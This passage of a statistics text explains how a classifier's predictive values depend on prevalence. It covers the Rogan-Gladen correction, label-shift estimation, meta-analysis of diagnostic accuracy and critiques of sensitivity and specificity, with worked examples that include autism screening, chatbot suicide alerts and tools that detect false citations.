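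q = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

q = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

prevalence = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It subtracts the positive rate that would occur if nobody had the condition from the observed positive rate, then divides by Youden's index. In the running example, it gives the correct prevalence, (0.207 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 1%.

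For rare conditions, however, the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers. In the example, 20.7% of people test positive, and 20% would do so if nobody were ill. If the true specificity were 79% instead of 80%, the positive rate would be 21.7%, and the formula, still using 80%, would give a prevalence of 2.4%, more than double the true value. If the true specificity were 81%, the formula would give an impossible −0.4%. A study with 100 non-cases can't measure specificity nearly precisely enough to rule out an error of one percentage point.

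Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to HIV among pregnant women in East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. A rapid test was positive in 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and was negative in 31 of 32 uninfected women. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from about −5% to 10%.

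About 80% of the variance in this example comes from having only 32 uninfected women in the validation study. One of them tested positive. If none had, the corrected prevalence would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be −1.0%. As Edwards and colleagues point out, a negative estimate means that the positive rate and the assumed accuracy cannot both be right. Inputs that produce a positive estimate can still be wrong.

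Even a very specific test needs a large validation study. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *When Bayes goes bad*, examine a survey of COVID-19 antibodies among blood donors in Melbourne in late 2020. The test was positive in 77 of 4,799 samples (1.6%). In validation, it had detected 97 of 102 known infections and was negative for 797 of 800 samples from before the pandemic. The formula gives a prevalence of 1.3%. Varying specificity over its 95% confidence interval gives estimates from 0.5% to 1.6%, while varying sensitivity over its own interval gives estimates only from 1.26% to 1.39%.

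Using the corrected prevalence to calculate a PPV adds further uncertainty, because specificity enters the calculation twice. If specificity is lower than assumed, there are both more false positives and fewer true cases. In Melbourne, the PPV is 77%, but it ranges from 32% to 92% over the same interval for specificity. If an outside source fixed the prevalence at 1.3%, the range would be only 53% to 91%. An analyst who simulates the interval should therefore calculate the prevalence from each drawn sensitivity and specificity instead of drawing it independently.

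More sophisticated models don't necessarily help. The original analysts of the Melbourne survey used a Bayesian model that estimated specificity and prevalence together and adjusted for differences between donors and the public. As they added characteristics such as postcode and age group, the estimated prevalence fell towards zero, even when they used the model to predict prevalence only among the donors. Kuh and colleagues traced the fall to feedback in the model. Each added characteristic changed the range of prevalences that were likely under the model before it was fitted to the data, which shifted the estimate of specificity and so lowered the estimated prevalence.

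### Label-shift estimation

Machine-learning researchers use the same idea and call it label-shift estimation. With more than two classes, they replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for cases from each true class, and solve the resulting equations. The two-class version is the Rogan-Gladen formula.

Another version uses the classifier's scores to estimate the deployment prevalence in repeated steps. It starts from the study's prevalence, calculates each person's probability of having the condition, and uses the average of these probabilities as the next estimate. In the running example, the first estimate is 50%. At that prevalence, a positive result means an 82% chance of the condition and a negative result an 11% chance. Since 20.7% of the deployment population test positive, the average is 26%. Repeating the calculation from 26%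 gives 16%, then 11%, and the estimates eventually settle at 1%. Full scores can provide more information than positive and negative results, because a very high score is stronger evidence than one just above the threshold. The method requires scores that were accurate probabilities in the study.

All these methods assume a pure prevalence shift, and their results can be badly wrong if sensitivity or specificity also changes. Suppose the true prevalence is 1%, but specificity in deployment is 75% instead of the study's 80%, perhaps because more people have a similar-looking illness. The positive rate rises to 25.7%. The Rogan-Gladen formula, using the study's specificity, treats the extra false positives as cases and gives a prevalence of 8.1%. Bayes' theorem then gives a PPV of 28%, when the true PPV is 3.5%. The classifier's results alone would not reveal the mistake, because a prevalence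 of 8.1% with the original specificity would produce the same positive rate. Checking even 50 of the positive results against the reference standard probably would reveal it, because about two would be correct instead of the expected 14.

### A workflow for prevalence shifts

Godau and colleagues use an estimate of prevalence to adapt an image classifier to a new hospital. Their procedure requires no labelled images from that hospital and no retraining of the network.

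First, the user estimates the prevalence of each class in deployment and checks that the disease causes the appearance of the image, rather than the reverse. Next, the user recalibrates the scores on the original labelled data, weighting each class by its deployment prevalence divided by its share of those data. If half of the data are positive and the deployment prevalence is 1%, each positive image gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each negative image 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The recalibration divides the classifier's raw scores by one constant and adds a separate constant for each class. Temperature scaling, the common method, only divides the scores, so it cannot correct for a change in prevalence.

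The third step is to choose a performance measure that includes the deployment prevalence. Godau and colleagues recommend expected cost, which multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its cost and by the prevalence of the true class, then adds up the results. If all errors have the same cost, expected cost is one minus accuracy. For each image, the user then picks the class with the lowest expected cost. Finally, Godau and colleagues advise testing the adapted classifier on real data from the new hospital.

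In their experiments on 30 tasks, recalibrating this way kept the scores close to accurate probabilities as the imbalance grew to ten to one, and reduced expected cost by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. The benefit remained when the prevalences they used were slightly wrong. The journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds experiments that used prevalences from label-shift estimation, and concludes that such estimates are accurate and reliable.

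These results are encouraging for moderately uncommon diseases. But an imbalance of ten to one in a two-class task is a prevalence of 9%, and the difficulties with specificity become severe at 1% or below. Godau and colleagues also created the shifts in their 2023 experiments by resampling, so only the prevalence changed. A new hospital may differ in other ways, so the final step of testing on its data is still necessary.

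### Reweighting when the sampling fractions are known

Researchers who sampled from a defined group of patients often know what fraction of each kind of patient they kept. They can then weight each person in the sample by one divided by that fraction. In the study of leg clots, for example, each sampled patient without a clot counted 3.48 times. If the fractions depend only on disease status, this weighting gives the same PPV as Bayes' theorem with the original group's prevalence.

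Weighting can also correct for other sampling choices. In the earlier example of partial verification, where doctors checked only one negative result in ten, counting each verified negative ten times restores the true sensitivity and specificity. A team that added difficult cases can weight them back down to their usual share if it recorded how many such cases it started from. Bayes' theorem alone cannot make these corrections, because it adjusts only the ratio of people with the condition to people without it.

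The confidence interval must account for the weights. *Comparison of approaches to estimate confidence intervals of post-test probabilities* tested six methods on samples of cases and controls drawn from a large diagnostic study. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, did slightly better than the others. The paper also suggests testing the full group when prevalence is 20% or higher, because sampling controls then saves little work.

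### Autism screening from video

Liaqat, Helvaci and colleagues (2026), in *ASD-FEAT*, calculated predictive values for a deployment population for an autism screen based on three-minute videos of infants and toddlers at play. The classifier uses behaviours such as looking at faces, smiling and making sounds. About 7.5% of their cohort had autism, compared with 3.2% of American children.

| Source of the behaviour data | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the cohort | PPV at 3.2% |
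|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders | 80.9% | 81.3% | 26.0% | 12.8% |
| Software | 69.4% | 76.8% | 19.8% | 9.2% |

With human coders, about seven of every eight positive screens would be wrong, and Liaqat and colleagues conclude that the score is not adequate as a screen on its own. With the fully automated version, the one that could be used cheaply on large numbers of children, about ten of every 11 positive screens would be wrong. Their 95% interval for the 12.8% is 11.3% to 14.2%. They based it on how much the result varied between the parts of the data on which they tested the classifier, and took the 3.2% as exact.

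Another of their results shows why the order of the calculation matters. For a version that used only looking and sounds, on a smaller group of children, they report a PPV of 22.2% (interval 1.9% to 42.5%) at a prevalence of 3.2%. The average sensitivity and specificity, 50.9% and 86.5%, give a PPV of only 11% at the same prevalence. They probably converted each test portion's results to a PPV separately and then averaged the PPVs. A small portion with almost no false positives has a PPV near 100%, which pulls up the average. It is safer to pool the counts first and convert once.

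### Suicide alerts in the Sona chatbot

Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, describe an alert system for Sona, a chatbot for mental well-being. After each conversation, a language model reads the transcript and decides whether to alert a clinician, who then tries to contact the user. They tested the model on benchmark dialogues labelled by four clinical experts. It flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thoughts and 2 of 309 without them. Sensitivity was therefore 100% (95% confidence interval 93.8% to 100%) and specificity 99.4% (97.7% to 99.8%).

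In this sample, 58 of the 60 alerts were correct, a PPV of 97%. But 16% of the dialogues were positive, and the share among Sona's real conversations is probably far lower. The next table gives PPVs calculated with Bayes' theorem for a range of illustrative prevalences. These PPVs were not measured among Sona's users.

| Share of conversations with active suicidal thoughts | PPV | PPV over the interval for specificity |
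|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% | 4% to 33% |
| 0.3% | 32% | 12% to 60% |
| 1% | 61% | 31% to 83% |
| 3% | 83% | 57% to 94% |
| 10% | 94% | 83% to 98% |

The 1% rate in the Ash sample gives some guidance on prevalence in deployment, although it came from a different chatbot and included self-harm. At that rate, most alerts would be correct, which is a good result for such a rare condition. At 0.1%, about six of every seven alerts would be false alarms. The ranges are wide because the specificity estimate is based on only two false positives. The PPV at 1% would be 51% with one more false positive and 76% with one fewer. Observing the roughly 23 false positives suggested above would take about 3,600 negative dialogues.

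The questionnaire from the study's second phase gives the wrong prevalence for this calculation. In that phase, 133 of 650 participants (20.5%) reported recent thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves, and putting 20.5% into Bayes' theorem gives a PPV of 98%. But the 20.5% is a proportion of people, not conversations, and it includes passive thoughts that the benchmark did not count as positive. Glasner and colleagues had also recruited only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety for this phase, so as to see enough alerts.

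The model raised 50 alerts in 30 days of real use, but Glasner and colleagues do not report how many conversations it read or how many of the alerts were correct, so we cannot calculate the prevalence or the positive predictive value from them. Even if we knew the share of conversations flagged, we could estimate the prevalence only roughly. If the true prevalence were 0.1%, the model would flag about 0.75% of conversations, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of prevalence could be anything from a negative number to 0.5%, depending on which value in the interval for specificity we used.

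The benchmark's specificity may also be too high for real conversations. Glasner and colleagues counted a dialogue as negative only if it contained neither a current crisis nor any weaker sign that would justify an alert, which excluded ambiguous dialogues. Some real users will talk about past suicidal thoughts or feeling hopeless. A clinician might want an alert for some of these conversations, but each alert would be a false positive under the study's definition of active suicidal thoughts. If such ambiguous conversations made up 2% of the negatives and the model flagged half of them, the PPV at a prevalence of 1% would be 38% instead of 61%.

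## Comparing and pooling results across studies

Suppose two teams test the classifier in the running example. The first team uses 100 people with the condition and 100 without it, and finds a PPV of 82%. The second tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 (5%) have the condition, and gets 45 true positives and 190 false positives, for a PPV of 19%. The classifier's sensitivity was 90% and its specificity 80% in both studies, but someone who compared only the PPVs would think it had done badly in the second.

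A third team tests a worse classifier, with 70% sensitivity and specificity, on a half-and-half sample. Its PPV is 70%, though even a coin toss would have a PPV of 50% in that sample. The 70% looks far better than 19%, but the classifier's PPV would have been 11% among the second team's 1,000 people.

### Ranking two classifiers

If one classifier has both a higher sensitivity and a higher specificity than another, its PPV and NPV are also higher at every prevalence, because it misses fewer people with the condition and gives fewer false alarms to people without it.

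Often, though, one classifier is more sensitive and the other more specific. The running example's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, while a stricter one might have 60% and 99%. PPV odds are the prevalence odds multiplied by the positive likelihood ratio, and the prevalence odds are the same for two classifiers used on the same people. The positive likelihood ratios are 4.5 and 60, so the stricter classifier has the higher PPV at every prevalence. The more sensitive classifier has the higher NPV at every prevalence because its negative likelihood ratio is lower (0.125 versus 0.40).

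Neither ranking is enough to decide which classifier to use. The next table shows the effect of switching from the stricter classifier to the more sensitive one in a health service that tests 10,000 people.

| Prevalence | Extra cases found | Extra false alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 1,881 | 63 |
| 10% | 300 | 1,710 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 950 | 0.6 |

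The last column is the difference in false positive rate divided by the difference in sensitivity, multiplied by (1 − prevalence) / prevalence. If missing a case does as much harm as ten false alarms, the more sensitive classifier is the better choice only when prevalence is above about 6%. The stricter classifier has the higher PPV both above and below that prevalence.

### HALLMARK: ranking tools that detect false citations

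Language models sometimes invent references, and some scientific conferences now use software to check submitted papers for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compares 13 such tools. A positive result means the tool flags a citation as false. False citations include those that give the wrong authors or venue for a real paper. In the main test set, 54% of the 1,119 citations were false.

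The table shows six of the tools. The DOI lookup only checks whether a citation's permanent identifier leads anywhere, and the other five are language models that judge the citation without looking anything up. The likelihood ratios, the PPVs at 54% prevalence and the F1 scores at 2% prevalence follow from the published sensitivities and false positive rates.

| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio | PPV at 54% | PPV at 2% | F1 at 54% | F1 at 2% |
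|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 95.0% | 9.5 | 92% | 16.3% | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 84.6% | 5.9 | 87% | 10.7% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 83.9% | 5.7 | 87% | 10.4% | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 95.7% | 5.1 | 86% | 9.4% | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 58.9% | 2.0 | 71% | 4.0% | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 29.8% | 1.3 | 61% | 2.6% | 0.73 | 0.05 |

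Ranking the tools by PPV gives the same order at both prevalences, and this order matches the ranking by likelihood ratio. But the PPVs are much lower at the lower prevalence, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise about five false alarms for each false citation it caught. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a tool's rank and its usability as separate questions, and only judging usability requires a prevalence.

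Ranking tools by F1 can give a different order when prevalence changes. In the test set, the DOI lookup has by far the lowest F1 of the six tools, but at a prevalence of 2% it scores higher than GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A conference that chose a tool by its F1 in the test set would prefer DeepSeek-V3.2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at 2% prevalence about 38 of every 39 DeepSeek-V3.2 flags would be wrong.

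The order by PPV doesn't depend on prevalence, which is useful because nobody knows the prevalence of false citations well. Kim and colleagues use 2% as a realistic figure for a conference, but it may be much too high. They cite an audit that found invented citations in 53 of 4,841 accepted papers (1.1%). If every accepted paper had 50 references, and each of those 53 had two invented ones, the prevalence among citations would be about 0.04%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's PPV would be about 0.4%. The audit may have missed some invented citations, and rejected papers may contain more. But Gemini 2.5 Pro would have the highest PPV of the six at any of these prevalences.

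Kim and colleagues suggest a tool with high sensitivity, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, for a conference that considers a missed false citation much worse than a false alarm. But in their results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has slightly higher sensitivity and far higher specificity than DeepSeek-V3.2, so it is the better choice at any prevalence, however the conference weighs the two errors. The suggestion may date from an earlier run in May 2026, when Sonnet's sensitivity was only 78%.

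They also write that the tools' relative order stays the same at any deployment prevalence. This is true for PPV as long as sensitivity and specificity don't change, but sometimes they do. On papers from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended, Gemini 2.5 Pro's false positive rate rose from 5% to 25%, and its likelihood ratio fell from 9.5 to 2.5. Sonnet's likelihood ratio, from the May run, was 6.1 on the older papers and 6.8 on the newer ones. At a prevalence of 2%, Gemini's PPV would drop from 16% to 5%, while Sonnet's would stay between 11% and 12%. The models' order reverses because the citations are different, even though the share of false ones is held constant.

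### Why thresholds matter in a comparison

Ranking by likelihood ratio usually favours the classifier with the stricter threshold. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each class, a stricter threshold would give the running example's classifier a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, raising its likelihood ratio from 4.5 to 8. A reader who saw the two pairs of figures in different studies might conclude that the second classifier separated the groups better, even though both studies tested the same one.

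For example, Kim and colleagues looked up each citation in three databases of scientific papers and tried three rules for flagging it.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the paper | 83.5% | 27.1% | 1.1 |
| Flag if most databases lack it | 41.7% | 79.9% | 2.1 |
| Flag if all three lack it | 25.1% | 95.1% | 5.1 |

All three rules use the same evidence. The number of databases that must lack the paper is a threshold, and raising it from one to three multiplies the likelihood ratio by more than four.

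A language model can have an implicit decision threshold even if nobody set one. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although the ranking of the models hardly changed. Between May and September 2026, Claude Opus 4.7's sensitivity rose from 75% to 91% and its specificity fell from 93% to 85%, much as if someone had lowered its threshold. Its likelihood ratio on the May figures was 10.4, which would have put it ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

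Researchers who have the scores can avoid the problem by fixing one measure and comparing the other, such as specificity at 90% sensitivity. RARE25 similarly ranked systems by PPV at 90% sensitivity. Because all the systems were tested on the same images, ranking them by specificity would have given the same order.

### Pooling sensitivity and specificity together

Differences in threshold also cause problems in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Suppose one team uses a low threshold for the running example's classifier and finds a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 60%. Another team uses a high threshold and finds a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 97%. Both measures average 78.5%. But at a threshold in between, the classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 86%, so the averages understate how well it can perform.

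Most reviewers face studies with different thresholds. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 meta-analyses from 2024, 24 of them about AI. Of the 83 that gave enough information, only 20 used one threshold throughout.

The usual remedy is the bivariate model, which Reitsma, Glas and colleagues (2005), in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*, proposed. It analyses each study's sensitivity and specificity as a pair. Derezea, Ades and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Support Document 25*, explain a version of it for NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which tests and treatments to use. Their version has two levels:

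1. Within a study, each person with the condition has the same chance of testing positive, which is that study's true sensitivity. Each person without it has a chance equal to the study's true false positive rate. The observed counts vary around these by chance, and vary more in small studies.
2. Across studies, the true sensitivities and false positive rates differ. The model converts them to log odds and assumes that the pairs follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, with two means, two standard deviations and a correlation.

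A lower threshold raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate, so differences in threshold between studies produce a positive correlation between the two. Converting the mean log odds of sensitivity and specificity back to proportions gives a summary value for each. Reviewers can also include a study characteristic, such as the type of clinic, as a covariate and estimate its effects on sensitivity and specificity separately.

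The spread of sensitivity and specificity across studies matters as much as their means. Derezea and colleagues pooled 19 studies of a blood test for acute heart failure, all with about the same threshold. The summary sensitivity was 95% and the summary specificity was 63%. The log odds of a false positive had a standard deviation of 1.09 between studies, which implies that the true specificity is between about 17% and 94% in the middle 95% of settings. At a prevalence of 20% and a sensitivity of 95%, the PPV would be 39% with the summary specificity, 22% with the lowest specificity in that range, and 79% with the highest.

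A hospital can narrow the range with its own records. Suppose 20% of its patients have heart failure and 40% test positive. If the sensitivity is 95%, true positives make up 19% of all patients, and the remaining 21% who test positive are false positives. The PPV is then about 48% (19/40), and the specificity is about 74% (59/80).

The other common model, the hierarchical summary ROC model, gives each study its own ROC curve and a position on that curve, and reviewers report an average curve. Derezea and colleagues explain that the two models are mathematically equivalent when they include no study features, so the choice is about what to report. A single summary point makes sense if every study used the same threshold, but a curve is more informative if thresholds varied or depended on someone's judgement, as when dentists look for early tooth decay on X-rays. In 45 studies of such X-rays,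 the correlation between sensitivity and false positive rate (in log odds) was 0.52. It would have been 1 if all the studies had lain on one ROC curve, so differences in the dentists' thresholds can explain only part of the variation.

An average curve shows which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are achievable, but not which threshold produces each one. When studies report numerical thresholds, a third model can estimate both measures at each threshold. Derezea and colleagues applied it to three studies of a stool test for bowel cancer. At a threshold of 10 micrograms of blood protein per gram of stool, sensitivity was 84% and specificity was 88%. At 100 micrograms, sensitivity was 69% and specificity was 96%. The three studies included only 51 people with cancer, so the interval around the 84% estimate runs from 55% to 100%.

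Many reviewers still pool sensitivity and specificity separately, which ignores the correlation between them. Mischinger and colleagues examined analyses that looked for reasons why studies differed, and found that 14 of the 44 whose model they could identify (32%) used separate models.

### Pooling predictive values instead

Derezea and colleagues advise against pooling PPVs because PPVs depend so heavily on prevalence. In the running example, the two invented studies have PPVs of 82% at a prevalence of 50% and 19% at a prevalence of 5%. Averaging these PPVs on the log-odds scale gives 51%, which would be the right PPV at a prevalence of 19%, but neither study had that prevalence.

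Leeflang, Deeks and colleagues (2012), in *Bivariate meta-analysis of predictive values of diagnostic tests can be an alternative*, tested whether this matters in practice. They reanalysed 23 meta-analyses with 346 studies, again leaving out case-control studies. For each one, they fitted the bivariate model once to sensitivity and specificity and once to PPV and NPV.

The model fitted sensitivity and specificity better in 11 meta-analyses and predictive values better in 12. Predictive values varied more between studies than sensitivity and specificity did in most of the 23, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Leeflang and colleagues also used Bayes' theorem to calculate predictive values from the pooled sensitivity and specificity and each meta-analysis's median prevalence. These differed from the directly pooled predictive values by a median of one percentage point. The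 largest difference was ten points, in a meta-analysis of tests for precancerous changes in the cervix, where prevalence ranged from 17% to 95%.

A pooled PPV roughly describes a study with a typical prevalence, so it should agree with Bayes' theorem at the median prevalence. These results therefore don't show how well a pooled PPV would work for a clinic with a different prevalence. PPV or NPV changed significantly with prevalence in 17 of the 23 meta-analyses, which suggests that a pooled PPV would often be inaccurate for such a clinic.

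Leeflang and colleagues have a good argument for pooling predictive values when doctors can verify only positive results, for example by biopsying a lump seen on a scan, because the PPV is correct even if negative results go unverified. Even then, comparing two tests by their pooled PPVs is risky, because researchers may have studied one test mostly at higher prevalences.

One way to pool predictive values across studies is to include each study's prevalence in the model and report the predictive values at a low, a middle and a high prevalence. A doctor can then use the values for the prevalence closest to their clinic's. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* covers this approach and a simpler one, which combines pooled sensitivity and specificity with a local prevalence.

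Including prevalence helps most when sensitivity and specificity change with it, as Murad and colleagues found they often do. In the blood pressure example, a model fitted to studies from both clinics and the general population could show that PPV falls less steeply than the simple formula predicts. But such a model needs many studies. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide for reviewers, recommends at least ten for each study feature in the model, and the median meta-analysis in Mischinger and colleagues' sample had only ten in total.

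Other statisticians model sensitivity, specificity and prevalence jointly as three outcomes. Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, extended such a model to heart scans, some of which are too poor to read. *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies* avoids three-outcome models because their correlations are hard to estimate reliably. Derezea and colleagues advise against these models because an average prevalence is meaningless if some of the studies are case-control. They prefer to include prevalence as a study feature that affects sensitivity or specificity.

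*Tailored meta-analysis* points out that all these models can still produce an average that fits no particular clinic. Derezea and colleagues find it hard to imagine a setting where accuracy exactly equals the pooled mean. If one study closely resembles the deployment population, they suggest using the model's estimate for that study, which is partly based on data from the other studies.

### A pooled PPV for AI electrocardiogram readers

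*Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* pooled PPVs from ten studies of AI systems for detecting heart attacks and got 73.3% (95% confidence interval 50% to 88%). One of the ten, with 30,761 of the 94,510 participants, was a case-control study, so its PPV depends partly on how many controls its researchers chose. The review also pooled the retrospective and prospective studies separately.

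| | Retrospective studies | Prospective studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92.3% | 66.2% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 29.8 | 9.5 |
| PPV | 80.2% | 47.7% |
| Prevalence implied by the PPV | 12% | 9% |

The last row comes from solving Bayes' theorem for prevalence. For the retrospective studies, the PPV odds are 0.802 / 0.198, or 4.05. Dividing by the likelihood ratio gives prevalence odds of 0.136, which is a prevalence of 12%. The same steps give 9% for the prospective studies.

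Most of the 32-point gap between the two PPVs comes from the prospective studies' lower sensitivity and specificity, rather than from heart attacks being rarer in those studies. A reader couldn't tell this from the PPVs alone. With the retrospective studies' sensitivity and specificity, a fall in prevalence from 12% to 9% would lower the PPV only from 80% to 74%. Keeping the prevalence at 12% and switching to the prospective studies' sensitivity and specificity would lower it from 80% to 56%. The fall in specificity contributes more than the much larger fall in sensitivity because it more than doubles the false positive rate, from 3.1% to 7.0%.

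This calculation is only a rough guide, because the reviewers pooled each measure separately and the four results may not fit a single two-by-two table. Checking it against the pooled NPVs gives the same prevalence of 12% for the retrospective studies (NPV 98.9%), but about 7% instead of 9% for the prospective studies (NPV 97.5%). There were only three prospective studies, and the confidence interval for their specificity runs from 64% to 99%. If the specificity were 99%, their likelihood ratio would be 66, higher than that of the retrospective studies, and lower accuracy could not explain any of the gap.

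The type of heart attack may also explain more of the fall in accuracy than study design does. Some heart attacks produce a clear change in the electrocardiogram called ST elevation, and the AI systems detected 94% of these but only 65% of the others. Six of the seven retrospective studies looked for heart attacks with ST elevation or a blocked artery, while the largest prospective study looked for heart attacks of any kind. The studies also set their thresholds differently, and some did not report whether they had fixed them in advance. When the reviewers left out the case-control study, the PPVs for heart attacks without ST elevation varied much less.

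The review advises caution about its pooled PPV of 73% because prevalence differed between the studies. In an emergency department where 3% of the patients tested are having a heart attack, the pooled sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 96% would give a PPV of 41%. The sensitivity and specificity from the prospective studies would give a PPV of 23%.

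## The objection that sensitivity and specificity do not inform decisions

A doctor in that emergency department who sees a positive reading wants to know how likely it is that the patient is having a heart attack. At a prevalence of 3%, that probability is 41% or 23%, depending on which studies one trusts. The pooled sensitivity of 89.4% is the share of patients having a heart attack whom the AI flags, but the doctor doesn't yet know whether this patient is having one.

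Manski concludes that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions. In his model, a doctor compares the patient's probability of illness with a treatment threshold, the probability at which treating and not treating are equally good:

treatment threshold = harm of treating a healthy patient / (that harm + benefit of treating an ill patient)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The doctor compares the PPV with 10% after a positive result, and one minus the NPV with 10% after a negative result. Neither comparison uses sensitivity or specificity directly. Manski likewise writes that he knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions.

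Other critics object that sensitivity and specificity ignore everything else a doctor knows about the patient, and still others that researchers wrongly treat the two measures as constants. Any of these objections could be right without the others, and they have different answers.

### Conditioning in the wrong direction

The statistician Harrell (2017), in *Clinicians’ Misunderstanding of Probabilities Makes Them Like Backwards Probabilities*, compares sensitivity to a baseball announcer who sees a batter get a hit and then gives the chance that the batter is left-handed. Spectators can already see which hand the batter uses, and want to know the chance of a hit. Harrell would prefer medical schools to teach sensitivity and specificity only to show how not to think about a problem.

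His best argument is that Bayes' theorem is an unnecessary step when researchers have tested a representative group. In the study of leg clots, for example, the D-dimer test's sensitivity was 271/289 and the prevalence was 289/1,295. Multiplying them cancels the 289 and leaves 271/1,295, the share of all patients who were true positives. The number of patients without a clot cancels in the same way. The formula therefore gives a PPV of 271/892, or 30%, which readers could have taken directly from the top row of the table.

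Harrell adds that sensitivity and specificity need correcting when doctors verify mainly positive results, and that the usual corrections cancel out when the predictive values are calculated. In *Future challenges for diagnostic research*, Choi describes a case in which such a correction reduced the sensitivity of a stool test for rectal tumours from 91.6% to 27.8%.

But the terms cancel only if sensitivity and prevalence come from the same patients, which isn't the case in a case-control study. Harrell largely accepts this. He can see a use for sensitivity and specificity in case-control studies, and in the discussion below his post he allows them where the needed data are missing. These exceptions cover most of the samples for which researchers leave out predictive values.

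A PPV from a population with a different prevalence doesn't give the doctor the right probability either. The 82% in the running example is the probability of disease given a positive result, but only at the study's prevalence. At a prevalence of 1%, the correct figure is 4.3%. If the threshold for treatment is 10%, a doctor who relied on the 82% would treat everyone who tested positive, even though 4.3% is too low to justify treating any of them on the result alone.

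Manski thinks researchers prefer sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure. Researchers can often establish who is ill only in special groups of patients, because if this were easy to do for everyone, the test would be unnecessary. He accepts that when both measures are the same in the population being tested, they can be combined with a known prevalence to calculate predictive values. His claim that sensitivity and specificity do not inform decisions is therefore true of the two measures on their own, but they can still be used to calculate the probability he wants doctors to use.

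A rough estimate of the prevalence is often enough, because a doctor only needs to know whether a patient's probability of disease is above the treatment threshold. In the running example, the PPV reaches the 10% threshold at a prevalence of 2.4%. A doctor who is confident that the prevalence is below 2% doesn't need the exact figure to know that a positive result is not enough to justify treatment.

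### Ignoring what else the doctor knows

In 2003, Moons and Harrell argued that diagnostic studies should put less emphasis on sensitivity and specificity. Bossuyt (2010), in *Clinical validity*, groups them with critics who want researchers to estimate each patient's probability of disease from all available information, including history, physical examination and other test results.

Moons and Grobbee had given the reasons a year earlier in *Diagnostic studies as multivariable, prediction research*. Doctors don't make a diagnosis from a single test. Before a patient with suspected heart disease takes an exercise test, the doctor has already asked about symptoms and examined the patient. The doctor needs to know how much the exercise test changes the probability of heart disease estimated from those findings, and the test's sensitivity and specificity don't show this.

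The problem can be large. Suppose the classifier in the running example responds partly to fever, which the doctor can measure anyway. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the condition. The classifier detects 90 of them and gives false positives for 180 of the other 900, so its sensitivity is still 90% and its specificity still 80%.

| | Patients | Chance of the condition before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
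|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 260 | 31% (80 of 260) | 38% (76 of 202) | 7% (4 of 58) |
| No fever | 740 | 2.7% (20 of 740) | 21% (14 of 68) | 0.9% (6 of 672) |
| All | 1,000 | 10% (100 of 1,000) | 33% (90 of 270) | 1.4% (10 of 730) |

The overall PPV of 33% is too low for patients with a fever and too high for the rest. Applying Bayes' theorem to the individual patient can produce a larger error. A doctor who starts from a probability of 31% for a feverish patient and multiplies the odds by the classifier's likelihood ratio of 4.5 gets 67%, when the true figure is 38%. The doctor has counted the fever twice, once in the starting probability and again through the classifier. Bossuyt calls it a "leap of faith" to apply a group's likelihood ratio to a particular patient without knowing what affects the test's errors.

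Researchers could solve this by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with a fever (95% and 30%) and without one (70% and 92.5%). Bayes' theorem would then give the right answers. But ten yes-or-no characteristics would divide the patients into 1,024 groups, most nearly empty. Moons and Grobbee instead recommend a regression model that predicts disease from the patient's characteristics, adding information in the order doctors collect it. Researchers can then compare each patient's predicted probability with and without the test.

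I would not expect many doctors to do such calculations by hand, and Moons and Grobbee admit that few use prediction models.

 
Choi suggests software that takes simple inputs, does the complex part out of sight and returns a result that doctors can easily interpret.

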